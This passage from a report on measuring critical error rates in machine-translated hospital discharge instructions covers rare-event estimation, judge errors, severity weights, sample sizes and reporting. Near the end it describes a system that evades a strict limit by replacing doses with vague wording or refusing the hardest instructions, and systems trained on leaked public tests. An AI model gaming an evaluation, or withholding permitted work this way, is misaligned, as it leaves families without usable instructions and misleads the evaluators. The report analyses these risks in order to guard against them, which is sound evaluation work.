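2. The evaluator keeps the 100 prompts with the longest answers. The shortest of these answers sets a cut-off that about 10 per cent of random prompts reach.
3. Small random changes to the 100 prompts produce 900 new ones. When a changed prompt leads to an answer below the cut-off, the evaluator goes back to the previous prompt.
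4. The evaluator repeats the last two steps with higher cut-offs until at least 10 per cent of the answers reach the target length.

With m intermediate cut-offs, the estimate is 0.1^m times the share of final answers that reach the target. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the target was 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and the cut-offs were 878, 1,719 and 8,118. Of the final answers, 33.5 per cent reached the target, so the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 0.03 per cent. The estimate took 3,700 prompts. The same number of random prompts would have produced about one such answer on average, too few for a precise estimate.

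RARETRAP builds each prompt from 40 tokens, chosen by a random procedure based on the vocabulary of another model, usually a small one, so the prompts look nothing like ordinary questions. The provider's safety filter blocked 73 per cent of the initial prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Eshra and colleagues took the vocabulary from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct instead of Qwen3-0.6B, the estimated rate of extreme repetition for Qwen3.8-27B fell from 5.0 to 0.09 per cent. They describe their figures as controlled comparisons, not estimates of how often users would see these failures.

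Eshra and colleagues found that RARETRAP's estimates agreed with direct sampling in all four cases they checked, but they don't claim the same accuracy for much rarer events. The method also needs a measure that rises gradually towards the failure. Answer length works because an answer passes 2,000 and 8,000 tokens before it reaches 20,000, but there are no intermediate steps between a translation that includes a "not" and one that omits it. To use RARETRAP for reversed instructions, an evaluator would need a score that gets worse as a reversal becomes more likely. None of these studies tested translations.

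### Judge errors at very low rates

When there are millions of answers, software has to judge them, and even a very accurate judge may err more often than the model fails. If a judge wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, a perfectly safe model that attempted each query 10,000 times would have at least one flagged answer on 63 per cent of queries. That figure is close to the result for Qwen2.5-7B in the study by Angell and colleagues.

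Their results can't all be false alarms, though. If the judge were equally reliable for every model, the low figure for Olmo-3-7B would limit the judge's false alarm rate to about two in 100,000. False alarms could then account for at most 18 of the 74 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B. But a judge may be less reliable for some models, for example if a model tends to discuss a dangerous topic at length before refusing to help.

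Importance sampling can magnify a false alarm. In the example with two harmful answers, each harmless answer has a weight of about 2, because the model under test gives it twice as often as the proposal does. If the judge wrongly flagged one of the 250 harmless answers, that error would add 2/500, or 0.004, to an estimate that should be 0.0001.

Comparing importance sampling with direct sampling doesn't reveal the judge's errors when the same judge grades both sets of answers. People can check the flagged answers, starting with those with the largest weights, since a few of them may determine most of the estimate. They would also have to read some unflagged answers to find out what the judge misses.

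## Designing an evaluation that reports severe errors

Before testing a system, evaluators have to decide which errors count as critical, what unit to count them in, how many they will tolerate and what result would justify using the system. A hospital, for example, might tolerate critical errors in at most one per cent of its translated discharge instructions. Evaluators who make these decisions after testing can adjust the criteria, even unintentionally, until their preferred system passes.

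### Naming the harms

The hospital needs its own written list of critical errors, because the same mistake can be dangerous in one text and harmless in another. *Preliminary Stage*, a tutorial on MQM, makes this point about translation projects in general. Transius, a centre for legal translation at the University of Geneva, notes that even a punctuation error can be critical in a sensitive passage.

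The five error categories that Specia gave to WMT's annotators are a reasonable starting point. A hospital could choose not to count confused phone brands as severe errors and add missing instructions to the list. For example, Martos and colleagues gave their worst grade to a translation that kept "I do not feel good" but dropped the next sentence, which told the patient to take rescue medicines.

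An existing severity scale may not separate dangerous errors from less dangerous ones. Popov and colleagues' instructions for RATE put major and critical errors together in grades 4 and 5, along with offensive wording and incorrect key terms. A hospital that used those grades to calculate its rate of serious translation errors would count many that couldn't hurt a patient.

The best unit for reporting severe errors is the whole instruction, because that is what a patient takes home, and a rate per sentence or section would understate how many patients are at risk.

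The one per cent limit also needs a justification. If the hospital issues 10,000 translated instructions a year, the limit would allow up to 100 with a critical error. Not all of these would lead to harm, since some families would notice the error or ask a nurse. The hospital should apply the same test to its professional translations, which might not meet the limit either, judging by the errors Martos and colleagues found in such translations. In that case, the hospital would have to reconsider the limit or improve how it checks all its translations.

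### Weights, vetoes and separate reporting

An evaluator can weight critical errors more heavily in the quality score, fail a text or system for a single critical error (a veto), or report critical errors separately from the score.

MQM's scoring models weight errors by severity. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) defines a critical error as one that makes the entire content unfit for its purpose or risks serious physical, financial or reputational harm. By default, a critical error carries 25 penalty points, a major error 5 and a minor error 1. The evaluator divides the total points by the length of the text. In the paper's example, a text passes if it has at most 10 points per 1,000 words. A 1,000-word text with one critical error therefore fails, but a 2,500-word text with one critical error and no others has exactly 10 points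 per 1,000 words and passes. Lommel and colleagues note that many quality systems prevent this by automatically failing any text with a critical error.

The European Parliament uses a much heavier weight. Its Directorate-General for Translation's *Evaluation of translation assignments* (2024) sets penalties of 50 points for a minor error, 150 for a major one and 1,500 for a critical one, which it defines as an error that makes the content unfit for use. The evaluator can multiply these by a weight for the type of error, then calculates

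mark = 100 − 100 × penalty points / number of characters

With a type weight of 1, a critical error reduces the mark of a 1,500-character sample to 0. A 15,000-character sample with the same error gets 90, the same mark as if it had 30 minor errors instead, so one critical error is enough to fail a sample only when the sample is short.

Dividing the error total by text length makes sense for clumsy phrases, which annoy readers more when they come close together, but much less sense for a wrong dose, which is just as dangerous in a long leaflet as in a short one.

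ISO 5060, the international standard for evaluating translations, also uses penalty points. ISO's *Translation services* (2024) covers critical errors and severity levels in separate clauses. Balbo explains in *ISO 5060:2024* that translation companies and their clients decide what counts as critical, and gives a single wrong number in a medical text as an example. The standard offers guidance, so companies can't be certified against it. Its project leaders told Rasmusson in *ISO 5060* that evaluators should judge a translation only against the agreed specifications, and that the absence of something the client never specified isn't an error. A hospital that follows the standard should therefore list its critical errors in the contract.

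Christopher Kurz, one of those project leaders, had argued for a veto before the standard came out. In *The Maze Runner*, Vaasa and Kurz write that a critical error must mean "an instant fail of the translation". Their example shows why the score isn't enough. A critical mistranslation gets 14 points, and the evaluator divides the total points by the number of words. Scores below 0.0030 count as good quality and those up to 0.0090 as sufficient. One critical mistranslation in 2,650 words gives a score of 0.0053, so without the veto the text would be rated "sufficient", and a 5,000-word text with the same error would be rated "good".

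*Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025) describes a Japanese scheme that combines the two approaches. The scheme deducts 100 points for a critical error and requires someone to correct it before publication. This protects the reader of that text, but it doesn't establish whether the system is safe enough for texts that nobody will check.

To see how the choice affects a ranking, suppose two systems, C and D, each translate 300 instructions of 250 words. C makes 600 minor errors, 120 major ones and no critical ones. D makes 400 minor errors, 40 major ones and four critical ones, each in a different instruction.

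| Method | System C | System D | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQM's default weights, points per 1,000 words | 16.0 | 9.3 | D |
| The same, with 200 points for a critical error | 16.0 | 18.7 | C |
| Veto: one critical error fails the system | Pass | Fail | C |
| Separate reporting: points for other errors per 1,000 words | 16.0 | 8.0 | D |
| Separate reporting: instructions with a critical error (%) | 0 | 1.3 | C |

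With the default weights, D ranks higher than C and meets the limit of 10 points per 1,000 words, which C does not. C would rank higher only if a critical error counted for more than 150 points, six times the default. The ranking therefore depends on whether a reversed instruction is as bad as 100 clumsy phrases or 200, and few people could say which.

The effect of a veto, which fails a system for a single critical error, depends on the size of the test. A system that makes a critical error in one instruction in 1,000 would fail a test of 300 instructions 26 per cent of the time and a test of 3,000 instructions 95 per cent of the time. The more instructions a hospital tested, the more likely it would be to reject the system. A veto is therefore meaningful only with a fixed sample size, chosen to match a tolerable rate of critical errors.

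An evaluator who applies the veto to each instruction has to report the share of instructions that failed, because averaging the results would hide the failures again.

Separate reporting is the best of the three for most purposes, because it lets users apply their own limits. A hospital would choose C, and a company that translates film subtitles would probably choose D. The main weakness of separate reporting is that people like a single ranking and may sort by the mean alone. The hospital can avoid this by rejecting every system that hasn't shown a low enough critical error rate, then using the mean to choose among the rest.

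### The hospital's plan

To be 95 per cent confident that the critical error rate is below one per cent, the hospital has to check 299 instructions and find no critical errors. Allowing one critical error raises the number of instructions to 473, and allowing two raises it to 628. The table shows how often systems with different true rates would pass, assuming that reviewers notice every critical error.

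| Instructions checked | Critical errors allowed | Passes at a true rate of 0.1% (%) | Passes at 0.5% (%) | Passes at 1% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 74 | 22 | 5 |
| 473 | 1 | 92 | 32 | 5 |
| 628 | 2 | 97 | 39 | 5 |

All three tests are equally strict with a system at the limit, but the smallest rejects about a quarter of very good systems. A system with half the tolerable rate would usually fail all three, so a failure doesn't prove the system is over the limit.

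The hospital needs a separate sample for each language, since a good result in Spanish is weak evidence of a good result in Somali. This makes the smallest test less attractive, because a system with a true severe-error rate of 0.1 per cent in each of four languages would pass all four tests only 30 per cent of the time with 299 instructions per language, but 90 per cent of the time with 628.

The hospital also has to choose the test in advance. Suppose it checks 299 instructions, finds one critical error and then checks another 174 in the hope of passing the second test. A system with a true critical error rate of 1 per cent would have a 7.6 per cent chance of passing, instead of 5 per cent. Extending the sample after every error would raise the chance further.

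Reviewers will miss some errors, so the samples should be larger still. If reviewers catch 80 per cent of the faulty instructions, the hospital needs a sample of about 370 instructions if they find no errors, or about 590 if they find one. The hospital can estimate the share of faulty instructions that reviewers catch by planting known errors.

To estimate the rate of severe errors in everyday use, the hospital should draw the sample at random from instructions it has recently issued. Martos and colleagues skipped repeated diagnoses and instructions shorter than 75 words, which gave them a wide range of texts but not a random sample of what families receive. Of their 34 instructions, 27 consisted entirely of standard templates. A hospital with a similar mix could have professionals translate each template once and use machine translation only for text that doctors write themselves. The sample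 should then come only from that text. If the hospital also machine-translates templates, a sample with many copies of the same template will contain less information than its size suggests.

Qualified translators should compare each translation with its source and mark every passage that might contain a critical error, and clinicians should decide which of these passages could harm a patient. In the study by Martos and colleagues, each pair of translators first scored six instructions, compared their results and resolved their differences. Reviewers who look only for critical errors can ignore style, which saves time. The hospital can measure general quality on a smaller sample.

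Where qualified evaluators are hard to find, *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* suggests combining available bilingual reviewers' work with assessments by subject experts or users who read the target language. These readers could question an instruction to expect "changes in poetry" after surgery. But if they see only the translation, they can't know that 15 milligrams should be 1.5, so they can't replace the bilingual reviewers.

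In the United States, the hospital should test the translations after human review, because federal rules require that review when accuracy is essential. The test then covers the reviewer's mistakes as well as the machine's, which is closer to what the hospital wants to know.

### What to report

Suppose that the hospital checks 600 instructions in each of two languages, and its reviewers find 80 per cent of the faulty ones. It decides in advance that a language passes if the upper bound, after allowing for missed errors, is at most one per cent. The report could look like this, with invented results:

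| | Spanish | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions submitted | 600 | 600 |
| Instructions the system did not translate | 0 | 0 |
| Instructions reviewed | 600 | 600 |
| Mean quality score (0–100) | 91 | 92 |
| Instructions with a critical error found | 1 | 7 |
| Critical error rate found (%) | 0.17 | 1.17 |
| Upper bound, allowing for missed errors (%) | 0.99 | 2.73 |
| Worst group: changes to medicines, errors found | 1 of 200 | 5 of 200 |
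| Upper bound for that group (%) | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

Vietnamese would look slightly better on the mean scores. The Spanish result passes, but the true rate could be as high as 2.9 per cent for instructions that change a patient's medicines. If the hospital wants its limit to apply to these instructions too, it has to sample about 600 of them. It should also define the groups before the test, since the worst of many groups can look bad by chance.

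The report should list each critical error, because another hospital might grade it differently. It should also give the version of the system, the dates of the instructions, the reviewers' qualifications and how many planted errors they found. A column for professional translations, checked blind by the same reviewers, would show whether the machine adds to a risk that patients already face.

### Known failures and later changes

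A random sample of 600 instructions may miss a phrase that the system always gets wrong. The hospital can add a challenge set of known failures, such as "hold the kidney medicine", decimal doses, and deadlines for returning to hospital. WMT (2026) invites researchers to add such test suites to its main translation test because serious flaws can become "hidden in the average".

A challenge set can't give a critical error rate, because its designers choose how often each difficult phrase appears. A system that mistranslates 30 per cent of the items with "hold" would make this error in 0.6 per cent of all instructions if 2 per cent of them contained the word, but in 0.03 per cent if only 0.1 per cent did. Even if the hospital knew these frequencies, it could calculate only how much the failures it already knew about contributed to the rate. The release rule can still require a system to pass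 every item with a known danger, as well as meet the limit for the random sample.

The hospital should run the challenge set again and draw a new random sample whenever the supplier changes the system, because an update can fix old errors and introduce new ones. If the supplier can change the system without notice, the hospital should require notice in the contract or keep using a fixed version.

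Between updates, reviewers can check a random sample of 50 instructions each month. If the critical error rate jumps to 5 per cent, the sample has a 92 per cent chance of containing at least one critical error. If it rises to 2 per cent, the chance is 64 per cent, so the hospital might need a few months to notice. Over six months, the samples add up to 300 instructions, enough to update the upper bound if the system hasn't changed.

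Complaints and incident reports can reveal new kinds of failure to add to the challenge set, but they can't replace the monthly sample. A family that can't read the English version is unlikely to notice that the translation reverses its meaning, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence of safety.

### Can people agree on what is critical?

Many researchers distrust severity grades, which is partly why Freitag and colleagues left the critical grade out of WMT's version of MQM. Lommel and colleagues go further and argue that disagreement about individual segments comes from language itself, because readers interpret a text according to their own background. They think evaluators can agree on longer samples, but scores for single segments make no sense.

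This argument is weaker for the errors that matter most here than for style. Two people may interpret a polite phrase differently, but they can check whether the source has 1.5 milligrams and the translation 15. They may still disagree about whether the error could harm the patient. A written list and a clinician's decision reduce this problem because the hospital knows who will use the text and for what, whereas WMT's annotators had to judge severity for readers they knew nothing about.

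Vaasa and Kurz expect that, with good specifications and training, results will hardly depend on who does the evaluation. That seems too optimistic, because in the tests by Popov and colleagues one expert did not mark about a third of the severe errors that another had marked. The hospital should expect disputed cases and decide in advance how to count them. In the Spanish example, adding two disputed errors to the count would raise the upper bound from 0.99 to 1.6 per cent and turn a pass into a fail. Counting disputed errors as critical is the safer rule, and the report can give the figures with and without them.

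### Noisy rates, cautious systems and leaked tests

Critical error rates are usually too noisy to rank good systems, because telling two low rates apart can take tens of thousands of outputs, more than most hospitals could check. But the hospital first needs to know whether a system meets the limit, and checking a few hundred instructions can show that it does if its error rate is low enough. When two systems pass, the hospital can reasonably choose between them on general quality and price.

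A strict limit also creates an incentive to avoid difficult content. A system that replaces every dose with "take your medicine as your doctor told you" will never give a wrong dose. The hospital can count a missing or vague safety instruction as a critical error, consistent with Specia's guidelines, which include deletions. A system could also refuse to translate the most difficult instructions. If it withholds the riskiest 5 per cent, its error rate on the rest may look excellent even though one family in twenty gets no translation. The report therefore lists the instructions submitted and those the system didn't translate. Some vagueness will still be hard to classify, and reviewers may have to decide whether a patient could act on the text.

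Developers can also train on public tests, deliberately or by accident. WMT makes the source sentences of all its test suites public for research. A system that has learned those sentences could handle them well and still fail on slightly different ones. The hospital can draw each random sample from new instructions, which no supplier could have seen. Its challenge set is harder to protect, because the supplier may see the texts when the system translates them. The hospital can forbid training on them and regularly replace them with new phrases that test the same weakness. Once it has told the supplier that a sentence was mistranslated, a correct translation of that sentence shows little more than that the supplier fixed that error.

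### The cost of review and the lack of an alternative

*Preliminary Stage* describes qualified evaluators as scarce and expensive, and gives this as the main reason for checking samples instead of whole texts. The linguists in the study by Brewster and colleagues took 7.1 minutes per text. At that speed, checking 600 instructions would take about 71 hours per language, plus the clinicians' time. That is a lot for one test, but far less than the 1,180 or so hours it would take to correct 10,000 instructions a year.

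The objection is correct for less common languages. A hospital that issues 200 Somali instructions a year would need three years to collect a sample of 600. Having a translator check every one would be cheaper and safer. Hospitals that use the same system could also pool their samples if their instructions are similar.

The objection that a strict limit could leave patients with no translation is harder to answer. Martos and colleagues note that professional translations can arrive within 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional cases but more often take several days. A family going home tonight may otherwise get instructions in English that nobody at home can read. A system with critical errors in 2 per cent of instructions fails the hospital's test but might still prevent more harm than it causes.

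Where the rules permit it, the hospital could therefore set a higher error limit for urgent cases with no other translation available. It could also have an interpreter go through the medicines and warning signs by phone, give the family the English text, and send a checked translation later. But it should set this limit before the test and measure what happens to families who get only English. Without that comparison, the hospital could use a shortage of translators to justify almost any error rate.
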